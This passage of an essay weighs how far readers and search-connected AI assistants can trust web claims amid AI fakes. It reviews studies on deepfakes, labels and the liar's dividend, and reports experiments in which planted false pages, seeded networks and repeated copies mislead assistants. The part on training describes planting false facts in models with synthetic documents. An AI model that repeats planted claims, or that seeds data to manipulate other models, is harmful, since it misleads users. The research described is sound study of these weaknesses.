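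If the traveller believes a wrong ferry time, he pays €100 for a hotel. If he disbelieves a correct one, he takes an earlier boat and loses an afternoon that he values at €20. For him w is 5, so he should doubt ferry pages in general only if more than one in six is wrong. The carer can safely doubt a page only because she can telephone the pharmacist. A wrong dose could do serious harm, but so could giving no medicine because she distrusts a correct page.

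Acerbi and colleagues consider the objection that some falsehoods do extraordinary damage. They reply that a true statement could counter each falsehood, so missing the truth would be as harmful as believing the falsehood. This is plausible for a rumour about a vaccine, where both mistakes lead people to refuse the vaccine, but less so when someone who misses the truth looks it up elsewhere.

A large amount of inaccurate machine-written text would change this conclusion. If machines wrote half of all pages and were right only 60 per cent of the time, far less often than the evidence suggests, about 22 per cent of statements on the web would be false. Doubting every statement would then do less harm than trusting every statement if a false belief were more than about three and a half times as bad as a missed truth.

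But doubt may not affect true and false statements equally. If it lowers belief in false statements r times as much as belief in true ones, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + rw). A reader who mostly doubts falsehoods has a high r and can benefit from doubt even when falsehoods are rare. If he doubts only truths, r is zero and doubt never helps. Several experiments suggest how large r is in practice.

### Real voices that sound fake

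Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, tested 1,768 people with an online game that played one voice clip at a time. About half the clips were real, and 138 speech-generating systems had produced the rest. Players judged each clip real or fake and then saw the right answer. They recognised 64.1 per cent of the real clips, down from 72.7 per cent in a 2021 study with the same game. Accuracy on fakes hardly changed, falling from 72.9 to 71.2 per cent.

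Müller and Choong's figures indicate that people have become both more suspicious and worse at hearing the flaws in fake speech, though the researchers conclude that only suspicion has changed. Suspicion alone would also have led players to call more fakes fake. On the standard statistical model of such judgements, players as perceptive as those of 2021, but suspicious enough to reject 36 per cent of real clips, would have caught about 80 per cent of the fakes. The players actually caught 71 per cent.

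That is hardly surprising, because the fakes had improved. Players caught 65 per cent of the fakes from commercial services and from systems built like language models, compared with 75 per cent of those from older designs. The game also showed fakes more often if they had fooled earlier players.

The two groups of players and the two sets of clips differed, so the drop of 8.6 points may not reflect a change in the public. The players chose to take part, some may have played both times, and the 2021 study used only 13 speech-generating systems. The real clips in 2026 came from three collections, and some may have sounded less natural than those of 2021. A game in which half the voices are fake also invites more suspicion than an ordinary telephone call.

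### Warnings that make people doubt the news

*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of a warning by randomly assigning 897 Canadian adults to three groups. One watched a two-minute video about making political disinformation with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. Another watched a video about making art with the same tools, and the third watched nothing. Everyone then saw eight news items, four genuine and four AI-made fakes, and judged whether the events in them had happened.

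People who had seen the disinformation video were more likely to call an item fake. Their odds of doing so were 1.16 times those of the group that saw no video, a difference of about four percentage points when people reject around half the items. The increase was similar for genuine and fake news, so r was close to 1, and the video didn't make people better at telling the two apart. All three groups did only slightly better than chance.

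The evidence for added suspicion is modest. Tulin and colleagues calculated a separate index of each person's bias towards answering "fake" and found no significant difference between the groups. However, many viewers of the disinformation video wrote that it had scared them and that they did not know "what to believe anymore".

Hoes and colleagues (2024) found a similar side effect when they tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, most of the messages made people more sceptical of true claims, and many also reduced belief in false ones. In the United States, fact-checks that named the politician responsible lowered the rated accuracy of false claims by 0.35 points on a four-point scale and of true claims by 0.11, so r was about 3. For ordinary news coverage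 of misinformation, the drops were 0.14 and 0.13. If 5 per cent of claims are false, the fact-checks do more good than harm when a false belief is at least six times as bad as a missed truth. For the news coverage, it has to be about 17 times as bad. All of these effects had disappeared in a follow-up with the American participants a week later.

People may already doubt the news too much before anyone warns them. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. But they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. In Levine's lie-detection experiments, people leaned the other way, towards belief. Trust in the news is low, and being asked to judge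 headlines may itself make people more suspicious.

### Training that teaches people what to look for

Other studies suggest that people can learn to doubt more selectively. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans: written tips about common flaws in AI-generated pictures, the same tips with examples, a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how image generators work. The lessons raised people's accuracy on fake pictures by up to 13 percentage points without making them distrust real ones, so such lessons are worth giving no matter how rare fakes are.

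Psychological inoculation teaches people about manipulation techniques, often through a game or short video, before they meet them in the news. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that inoculation consistently made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* reports that the meta-analysis also found no general increase in distrust, which contradicts an earlier re-analysis of only eight studies.

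Unlike these lessons, the Canadian video showed what AI could do but gave no advice on how to recognise the results. People who are warned but not taught a skill can only doubt more. The skill must also fit the problem. Tips about odd shadows become useless once image generators stop making that mistake, and a false ferry time looks exactly like a true one. For unsigned pages that state a plain fact, general warnings and advice on where to check may be the only lessons anyone can offer.

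### What an AI label does to a true statement

Labels could make doubt more selective by directing it at machine-written text. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested this in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, each participant saw 16 headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT had written half of the headlines, and people had written the rest. Some participants rated the headlines' accuracy, and others rated their willingness to share them.

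The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered the ratings by 2.66 percentage points, while a "false" label lowered them by 9.33, so people didn't treat "AI-generated" as the same as "false". But the AI label lowered the ratings of true headlines as much as those of false ones, and it also lowered the ratings of human-written headlines that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the human ones.

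The second experiment showed why. The label did not lower ratings when participants read that "AI-generated" meant only that AI had improved the style or written a first draft. It did lower them when it came with no explanation, or when participants read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. People who see the label without an explanation evidently assume that AI did both.

A label seems to matter less when a text gives reasons. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* that the messages shifted people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human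 expert as the author. Most participants believed the labels. Perhaps readers can judge an argument for themselves but have to take a headline on trust. If so, labels will do the most harm to plain statements of fact, including correct ones about ferries and doses.

### Doubt that sends readers to a newspaper

Doubt may have a benefit that these experiments miss, because people who distrust what they see online might turn to better sources. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large and respected German newspaper:

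1. In February and March 2025, the newspaper invited its subscribers and some visitors to its website to take a quiz, and 17,199 people did.
2. About half of them, chosen at random, saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which were AI-generated. On average they got 28 per cent of the answers right.
3. The others had to say in which countries real news pictures were taken, and got 88 per cent right.
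4. The researchers compared the two groups' answers to a survey. For about 6,000 people, they could also follow visits to the newspaper's website and subscriptions.

The AI quiz made people more worried about misinformation and lowered their trust in the news by about 0.1 standard deviations. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell too, though by only 0.019 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Yet over the next three days, people who had taken the AI quiz visited its website 2.5 per cent more often than the comparison group. Five months later, 1.1 per cent more of them were still subscribers, which means about a third fewer had cancelled.

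Campante and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how much people trust a source from how much they need it. If fakes make every source less reliable, but harm a careful newspaper less than its rivals, readers can trust the newspaper a little less and still rely on it more.

This is good evidence that doubt need not lead to cynicism, at least among people who already have a newspaper they trust. About 94 per cent of those who took the quiz were subscribers. The extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers showed no increase, and after the first five days the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The newspaper had set the quiz, so readers may have seen it as an ally against fakes. One of the researchers works for the newspaper. Nobody measured whether the extra reading left people with more accurate beliefs.

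A second survey, of 1,683 different people in February 2026, found that the quiz had no effect on worry or trust. By then, readers may have learned nothing new from the quiz. Nearly everyone in both groups also gave the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* the highest possible trust score.

### The liar's dividend

General doubt also helps people who have something to hide. Law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the phrase "liar's dividend" for what someone gains by dismissing true evidence as fake when everyone knows that convincing fakes exist. This danger led Rini to worry about recordings as a check on testimony.

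Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, looked for this gain in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read about, or in some cases watched, one of four real politicians making an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some then read a false denial that the researchers had written and attributed to the politician. In one version, the politician claimed that nobody can know what is true when there is so much misinformation. In another, the politician blamed opponents for spreading a fake.

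Both versions of the denial worked against written reports. They raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations, even among supporters of the other party. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of people who saw no denial said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who saw one. The last experiment asked more clearly whether the politician had said the words, and a denial reduced the share who believed so from 44 per cent to about 36. Earlier experiments had found no clear change in belief, so some people may have forgiven the politician without being deceived by the denial.

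The denials mostly failed against video. Only one of four tests showed a gain, and that was for the version that blamed opponents. This suggests that Americans in 2022 still treated video as Rini's argument requires. But the last experiments ended in November 2022, before convincing video generators were widely available, so the result could well be different now.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from general doubt. In one experiment, a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation did almost as well as a claim of fakery, and the difference could have been due to chance. Politicians denied true stories long before deepfakes existed. A single false claim of fakery reduced people's trust in the media compared with an apology, but not compared with silence.

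Doubt can also come from the public itself. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, describes a case in which someone tweeted a deepfake allegation to protect a politician's reputation. In another case, a rumour spread that the militia leader Hmedti was dead, and people thought authentic footage was fake. Army supporters promoted the rumour, but part of the public was also inclined to believe it.

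Signatures on recordings could reduce the liar's dividend for some people and increase it for others. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the dividend is the probability that a careful viewer should give to a genuine, unsigned recording being fake. Let g be the share of recordings that are genuine, k the share of genuine ones with a signature that fakers can't forge, s the share of fakes that a detector catches, and f the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. If an unsigned recording passes the detector, the probability that it is genuine is

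P = g(1 − k)(1 − f) / [g(1 − k)(1 − f) + (1 − g)(1 − s)]

and the dividend is 1 − P. Suppose 95 per cent of recordings are genuine, and the detector catches 80 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine recordings. If nobody signs, the dividend is about 1 per cent. If 90 per cent of genuine recordings carry signatures, it rises to 10 per cent for the rest, and if 99 per cent do, it rises to 53 per cent. The fakes haven't become more common or more convincing. Honest people without signatures have simply become rarer, so a careful viewer has more reason to doubt them.

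### Doubt in court

A false claim of fakery can be useful even if nobody believes it. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, considers trials at the International Criminal Court, where a phone video may be the best evidence of an atrocity because the witnesses are dead or in hiding. A commander who appears in such a video giving an unlawful order can say that someone cloned his voice. He can say this with no effort, but the other side may need the original file, records from the website that hosted it and an expert's report to answer him. Even if the judges reject the claim, it can delay the trial.

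Judges can't simply ignore such claims, since some videos really are fake and the accused doesn't have to prove his innocence. Dashti proposes a procedure with three stages:

1. Whoever offers the video explains where it came from and how they preserved it, in as much detail as its importance and their resources allow.
2. Whoever objects gives a concrete reason to suspect this particular video, such as a conflict between its digital record and the account of how someone filmed it. The objector doesn't have to prove that the video is fake.
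3. If the reason is good enough, the judges examine the video more closely. They can order disclosure or call an expert, and may then give the video less weight or exclude it.

An objection would not pass the second stage if it said only that any video could be a deepfake, or that the footage lacked a digital signature. Dashti regards a missing signature as normally neutral in footage from war zones. This test is close to Adler's "special reason to object", but Dashti adds a safeguard for weaker parties. Judges should not dismiss an objection as vague if the other side holds the files needed to make it specific.

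It is still only a proposal, and the court has not yet ruled on a deepfake objection. It also depends on judges who can order people to hand over files. A reader who doubts an online video has no such power, and the person who filmed it may never learn that anyone doubted it.

### Who pays for the doubt

Well-known sources lose the least from general doubt and may even gain from it, as the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* did. In an experiment that Acerbi and colleagues cite, people accepted 65 per cent of true stories from prominent news sites but only 48 per cent of those from less prominent ones. A lesson in digital literacy then increased belief in the prominent sites and reduced it in the others, although both groups were reliable.

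Doubt also depends on politics. Pfänder and Altay found that people were markedly too sceptical of news that suited the other side, though not clearly so of news that suited their own. If warnings about AI give people a respectable reason to reject what they already disliked, honest speakers will lose the most trust among the audiences they most need to persuade.

Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Doubt about machines need not involve prejudice. Suppose a hospital receives ten anonymous complaints about wrong doses and knows that a program invented four of them. A manager who gives each complaint a 60 per cent chance of being true reasons correctly. But a nurse who wrote one of the true complaints still loses credibility through no fault of her own, and she can't recover it without giving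 up her anonymity. The manager can avoid most of this harm by treating 60 per cent as a reason to investigate every complaint. If he ignores them all, patients will be harmed too.

It takes a few seconds to accuse a writer of using AI, but a writer who didn't use it may be unable to prove so because she never kept her drafts and notes. One detector flagged 1.1 per cent of human-written pages on .com addresses from before ChatGPT. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 110 of 10,000 honest writers. Readers who rely on their own impressions would probably accuse many more. Altay and Gilardi's study of mislabelled headlines suggests that each accusation reduces readers' belief only slightly, but they measured the effect on one headline by an unnamed writer, and a student or journalist could lose much more.

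Honest disclosure can also put a writer at a disadvantage. A pharmacist who writes a page about a drug and has a model correct her spelling might label the page "AI-generated". Readers will tend to assume that a model wrote the whole page, and they will trust a correct dose less. A competitor who publishes unchecked machine-written text without a label avoids that loss of trust. The pharmacist would do better to state exactly what the model did, since the label did no harm in the experiment when people knew that AI had only improved the style.

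## AI systems that read the web to answer questions

When a traveller asks an AI assistant when the last ferry leaves, the assistant searches the web, reads some of what it finds and writes a reply. The traveller may never see the page the answer came from, so whether a false page misleads him depends less on his own caution than on how its developers built the assistant.

### From question to answer

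A typical search-connected assistant works like this:

1. A language model turns the question into one or more search queries.
2. A search program retrieves pages that share words with the query or that have a similar meaning on a numerical measure.
3. A ranking program puts the pages in order and keeps the top few.
4. The software gives the model a short extract from each page, or the full text if the model requests it.
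5. The model writes an answer from what it has read, or searches again.

Assistants built for longer research repeat this loop many times. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes one called WebThinker that chooses when to search while reasoning, and drafts its report as it goes.

A system can filter out a doubtful page at several points. The ranking program can place it too low to reach the model, the model can compare it with other pages, or a further search can find a better one. But ranking mostly measures relevance, and a false page about tonight's ferry is as relevant as a true one. The software can also remove a reason for doubt when it extracts text for the model. If the extract leaves out the date, the model can't detect that the timetable is last winter's. Researchers have tested parts of the chain from a claim to its citation, the passage cited and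 the reliability of the source, but according to the survey, no standard test yet covers all of it.

### What makes one page beat another

In an early test, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real web pages that gave opposite answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one page from each side and counted how often its answer agreed with each page. When they edited a page to add scientific references or make its tone more objective, the model agreed with it about as often as before or slightly less often. When they added a line at the top to state that the text was about the question, the model agreed with it considerably more often.

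The models included LLaMA-2 and GPT-4, which are now very old. Wan and colleagues also told them to use only the text provided, and left out web addresses and dates. The test therefore showed that the style of a credible page had little effect on the models, but not whether they would have given more weight to a health agency than to a blog.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models two conflicting tables about an invented person or thing and attributed each table to an invented source. Most of the models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users, which is roughly the order a cautious reader might use.

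When the same social media user's table appeared twice, the models' answers moved towards it by about 30 percentage points on average, and all 13 models now favoured it over the government's. When the table appeared once but was attributed to two different users, the shift was only about 6 points. The models gave more weight to a repeated copy than to a second witness, though a second witness should count for more. Telling them to ignore repetition helped only partly. Retraining one small model and prompting it about credibility removed nearly four-fifths of the effect.

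These models had to pick an answer without reasoning step by step, and larger assistants may do better. The result is still worrying, because anyone can publish the same sentence on the web a hundred times.

### One false page among many true ones

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built four small imitation internets with 15,476 articles about invented events, so that models could not answer from memory. In half the runs, they put one plausible false article at the top of the search results. The models could search without limit, and all the true articles remained available.

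*DRNOISE* (2026) used a harder test. The assistant could answer each of its 100 questions only by combining several records, for example by comparing safety certificates with delivery logs to find which supplier met two conditions. The study then added one ordinary-looking document that stated a wrong answer outright.

| Who answered | Test material | Correct without the false page | Correct with it |
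|---|---|---|---|
| People | Invented news | 98% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | Invented news | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Business records | 81.7% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Business records | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Business records | 88.7% | 1.0% |

The human figures come from a small sample, but they show that a careful reader could find the right answers. GPT-5 made about as many searches and page views per question with the false article present (6.6) as without it (6.5), and it stayed confident when it was wrong. In the test with business records, GPT-5.4 searched less, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1.

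A small formula in *DRNOISE* shows how much damage stopping early can do. Suppose an assistant needs to find m pieces of evidence, one after another, to refute a false claim, and that before each one there is a probability s that it stops and accepts the claim. Even if it always answers correctly once it has the refutation, the probability of a false answer is

1 − (1 − s)^m

If the assistant needs three records and has a 30 per cent chance of stopping before each, it will give the false answer 66 per cent of the time. A higher search limit wouldn't help, because the assistant stops before reaching it. Stopping early is only part of the problem, because in two of the three runs that the researchers examined closely, the assistant repeated the false claim after receiving evidence against it.

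GPT-5.4 could usually do the reasoning. When the researchers gave it all the records at once, along with the false document, it answered 91 of 100 questions correctly. In the search version, a general instruction to verify what it found raised its score only from 12 to 28. Instructions to check summaries against the underlying records raised the score to between 64 and 67, but whoever wrote them knew what the trap was.

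These tests measure the worst case, because every question has a false page planted for it. If only one question in a hundred had such a page, GPT-5.4's overall accuracy would fall from 81.7 to about 81.0 per cent. The true answers in the business records were also unusually hard to reach. When the researchers added a page that stated the right answer directly, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63. A harbour's own timetable is that kind of page, so the ferry question should be easier. But people who plant false pages target the questions where a wrong answer benefits them, rather than choosing at random.

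### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, argue in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network writes for chatbots more than for people. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims, using three styles of prompt for each claim. According to a copy of the full report in the AI Incident Database, the chatbots repeated the claim in 34 per cent of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48 per cent and did neither in 18 per cent.

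The academic study *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in April 2025 with 13 prompts, each put to every chatbot four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 cited a Pravda site.

The study accuses NewsGuard of using obscure prompts designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, not publishing all its prompts, and mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard did count debunkings separately, so the last complaint can only be about how it sorted particular answers, which outsiders can't check without the full set. The two teams also tested different chatbots and different claims. The academic figure comes from 416 answers to only 13 prompts, which provide much less evidence than answers to 416 different prompts would. Neither figure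 measures how often ordinary users come across the network's claims, since both teams started from claims they knew to be false.

NewsGuard attributes its result to deliberate seeding, which some researchers call "LLM grooming". In the academic study, the preferred explanation is data voids, subjects on which reputable pages are scarce. Fourteen of the 34 citations came from NewsGuard's own narrow prompts, and the other 20 came from prompts that closely matched obscure Pravda stories, for example about biological laboratories in Armenia. None came from the three prompts about claims that major news outlets had widely debunked.

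The two explanations are compatible. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids on purpose, and an article in Lawfare attributes some chatbot failures to voids and others to deliberate corruption. Someone who wanted to influence chatbots would do best to write about subjects nobody else covers, so successful seeding would produce much the same pattern as the academic study found. The pattern does show that volume alone achieved little, since millions of articles made no visible difference on subjects that good journalists had already covered.

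Later tests haven't settled how often AI tools repeat false claims. A writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) retried two of NewsGuard's prompts, and ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false. But in January 2026 NewsGuard reported that 11 leading AI tools repeated false claims about controversial news more than 28 per cent of the time.

### The hot dog champion

In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain recounts how, in early 2026, he published a single article on his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He invented a contest in South Dakota and ranked himself first. Within 24 hours, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact. He also invented traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them during the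 recording, Google's AI summary described two of them by name.

One could object that a claim this silly proves little. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone had ever searched for the subject, which made it easy to dominate. Germain had in effect created a data void and filled it himself, so the assistants had no contradicting page to weigh against his.

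Germain answers that a search engine at least shows people the page, where they can see that the man it calls the world's greatest hot dog eater also wrote it. Hume would have counted that as a reason for suspicion. An assistant gives the claim in its own words, and few people follow the link. Germain also found companies using the same trick for health products and financial advice, where a wrong answer could do harm. Google and OpenAI told him they knew about the problem and were working on it.

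Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then published a rival article naming herself the champion, but the AI kept naming Germain. He suspects that his BBC article and a few blogs helped him by repeating the claim. If he is right, the BBC article served as corroboration even though it explained that the claim was false.

### Four reading policies

Developers could have an assistant accept what it reads by default, require independent corroboration, rank pages by source, or report each claim with its source and let the user judge.

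Accepting claims by default takes the least time and computation. It also keeps true information that appears on only one page, such as a hotel's note that tonight's ferry will leave early. It works well when false pages are rare but fails badly when they aren't, as the experiments with planted pages show.

Requiring corroboration would have stopped Germain's claim on the first day, when only one page made it. A week later it might not have, unless the assistant could tell copies from independent reports. Telling them apart will probably become harder. In the experiments reported in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026), machines had written 67 per cent of the available pages but more than 80 per cent of those the search returned. Answers stayed as accurate as before, so users would have had no sign that their sources were becoming more alike. An assistant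 could also find its own earlier work and treat it as independent corroboration. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports simulations in which responses collapsed when AI systems retrieved articles they had written.

Requiring a second source also rejects true answers. Suppose an assistant finds 100 answers that each appear on only one page, and 90 of them are right. Requiring a second source avoids 10 false answers but loses 90 true ones, so it is better only if a false answer is more than nine times as bad as a missed true one. For the traveller, a wrong time was five times as bad as a missed correct one, so the assistant should tell him what the page says. It should require a second source when a carer asks about a dose, because a wrong answer there is much worse than a missed one.

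Distrusting sources also takes more computing. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested 12 search systems on pages that looked disreputable, were irrelevant or were false. As the pages went from entirely good to entirely bad, the average computing used per answer, measured in text processed and searches made, nearly doubled. For one version of GPT-5-nano, it rose three and a half times. If each search takes two seconds, ten more add twenty seconds. The carer would hardly mind that delay, but a traveller running for a boat might.

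Ranking by source takes less work, because the assistant can look up a site's rating almost instantly. *Toward Verifiable Misinformation Detection* (2025) describes a fact-checking system that consults a list of 2,847 rated sources. But a small island's ferry page won't be on such a list, and a general rating can mislead about a particular subject. Schuster and colleagues mention a classic study in which Americans believed the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer over the Soviet newspaper Pravda about atomic submarines, whereas the models' usual ranking would put a newspaper above a private individual.

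A source's appearance is a poor substitute for a checked identity. When the false document in *DRNOISE* looked like a post on an anonymous forum, GPT-5.4 adopted its answer on 54 per cent of the questions it had otherwise got right. The figure rose to 84 per cent when the document looked like a trade magazine article, and presenting it as an official audit made no further difference. In Rousseau and colleagues' experiment, some pages had the addresses of notorious fake-news sites but contained true information. Search-R1, a simple system, ignored the addresses and still answered about 80 per cent of questions correctly. GPT-5-mini, set to reason at length, kept searching for better sources, and the share of questions on which it used up its 100 searches rose from 32 to 63 per cent. Its caution would have been sensible on the real web, but in this experiment it led the system to miss correct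 answers.

The remaining policy, reporting the claim with its source, passes on a true claim found on only one page without vouching for it. But it relies on users to check the source. Most people don't open the links, and Germain says that some links lead to pages that don't contain the information. Neutral wording can also make a bad source seem more credible than it is. In the academic study of the Pravda network, about a third of the answers that cited the network without endorsing its claims presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". People may take even an admission of uncertainty as mild support, as they did when ChatGPT was unsure about false headlines.

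The assistant has to give the reason for doubt in the answer itself. For example, it could tell a traveller asking about a ferry that one undated page gives the time as 9.40, that it found no timetable from the harbour, and that he should telephone before relying on that time. This seems the best policy for most everyday questions, provided the assistant also prefers official sources, such as the harbour's own site, when they exist. When an error could injure someone, the assistant should withhold a figure it has found on only one unsigned page. If a carer asks about a dose, for instance, it should refer them to a pharmacist.

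### Whether cheap checks favour reductionism

People can't check everything they are told, but an AI assistant can run ten searches quickly. It may therefore be reasonable to expect an assistant to look for evidence before accepting a claim, even when it would be absurd to expect that of a person.

An assistant also answers many people. If n people ask the same question and it can reuse one check for all of them, checking pays when

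n × d(1 − p)L > c

where, as before, p is the probability that the claim is true, L the loss from believing it if it is false, c the cost of the check and d the share of falsehoods the check catches. Suppose the page is right 94 per cent of the time, a missed boat costs €100 and the check catches half of all errors. The check then saves each traveller €3 on average. If it costs €5, it isn't worthwhile for one traveller, but for a thousand it saves €3,000. At that scale the company could afford to pay somebody to telephone the harbour. The same arithmetic makes carelessness more expensive, since one false page can mislead all thousand.

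Shah and Ozgur add that developers can make an assistant follow a checking procedure every time, whereas a person who has learned the same procedure may skip it when tired. The experiments suggest developers will have to do this, because the assistants left plenty of searches unused.

But these arguments support a policy of checking, whereas reductionism requires reasons that do not ultimately rest on more testimony. The traveller can get such a reason by walking to the harbour and watching the boat leave. An assistant that only reads the web can't, because each search returns more testimony. It might find a thousand pages that agree about the ferry and still have no evidence from outside testimony, such as the snow on the roof of the train in Shogenji's example.

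Some assistants can run code to reproduce a reported software flaw, or put a proof through a checker. This gives them evidence that doesn't depend on the author's word, and they get it faster than any person could. On such questions, reductionism suits machines better than it suits people. To check a sailing time, an assistant would need something like a live signal from the ferry's transmitter. To check a drug dose, it would have to rely on clinical trials that other people ran and reported, as the pharmacist does.

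## AI systems trained on web text

When an assistant searches the web, someone can look up the page it used, but there is no such page when a chatbot answers without searching. If the carer asks it about a dose, its reply depends on patterns it learned in training from a huge collection of documents. Usually neither she nor the developer can tell which of those documents mattered, and anyone who wants to check them has to do it long before she asks.

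### Predicting text without judging it

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text:

1. The model reads the beginning of a document and gives a probability to every token that could come next.
2. The software looks at the token that does come next and calculates a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token.
3. The software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that p would be slightly higher next time.
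4. It does the same for the rest of the document and then for all the others.

No step in training depends on whether the document is true. If a page gives the last ferry as 9.40, training makes the model more likely to output "9.40", regardless of when the ferry leaves. If three pages give 9.40 and a fourth gives 10.15, a model that only reproduced frequencies would answer 9.40 three times out of four. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) states that language models "process all content as equivalent samples", so a joke about Apple's Tim Cook no longer cooking counts the same as his biography.

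Pretraining resembles default trust without the exceptions. Adler's rule lets a hearer stop believing when there is a special reason to object, while ordinary pretraining has no step where such a reason could block an update. But predicting a sentence is not the same as believing it, since a model also learns to continue novels and conspiracy theories. Developers later train the model to answer questions more carefully, which affects whether users see the false claims it can reproduce from pretraining.

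The procedure might still favour the truth if errors tend to cancel out. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with small models and mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, so a model that only copied frequencies would divide its probability evenly. When the wrong answers were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the right ones 59 per cent, though smaller models showed no such preference. When the wrong answers all followed one false rule, the right ones got between 44 and 49 per cent, and no model of any size preferred them. (A false rule of a different kind did slightly worse than the truth, for reasons that remain unclear.)

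If this holds for larger models and ordinary facts, a hundred clerks who each mistype a timetable differently will do little harm, and much less than a hundred pages that copy one chatbot's mistake.

### Planting false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied how thoroughly a model takes up a false story. They planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in an openly available model with 70 billion parameters:

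1. They wrote a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, such as one where bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.
2. A language model wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
3. They gave the 70-billion-parameter model further training on these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They tested whether it used the false fact in related tasks and kept to it when challenged.

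The model used most of the false facts it was trained on in tasks that didn't ask about them, such as writing code for a smart oven. It usually kept to them even after reading that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. Giving a second model more time to reason made almost no difference. Models held less firmly to false facts that contradicted basic science. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

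Slocum and colleagues also rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to famous people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular. The attribution made no difference, but it did matter that the documents stated the false fact clearly and didn't contradict one another. Getting a model to believe the fact typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

Real web text is less one-sided than the training text in this experiment, half of which concerned a single false fact that hardly anything disputed. On the web, a reader who finds a false ferry time can also find the harbour's own page. The experiment is a better guide to subjects that few pages cover, where one determined writer could produce most of a model's training text on the subject.

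Warnings inside training documents do little to stop models from learning false claims. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) describes earlier work in which models were trained on thousands of documents about the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Each document began and ended with a strongly worded note that none of it had happened, but the models still came to treat it as fact. In Penman's own tests, models trained on documents with such notes identified the claims as fictional only about 9 per cent of the time. Models have no trouble understanding the same notes in a prompt.

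For a human reader, a note that a story is false is about as plain a defeater as there could be. Penman suggests that the note may have little effect in training because it is so much shorter than the story. If so, the labels that European law requires on some machine-written text will do little good when developers leave them in the training data. The labels could still help developers decide which pages to leave out.

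Penman also trained a small extra network that alters the updates while a model learns from chosen documents. Models trained this way called the content fictional about 91 per cent of the time. The method has so far been tried on one model with 8 billion parameters, and someone still has to choose the documents.

### Learning which sources are reliable

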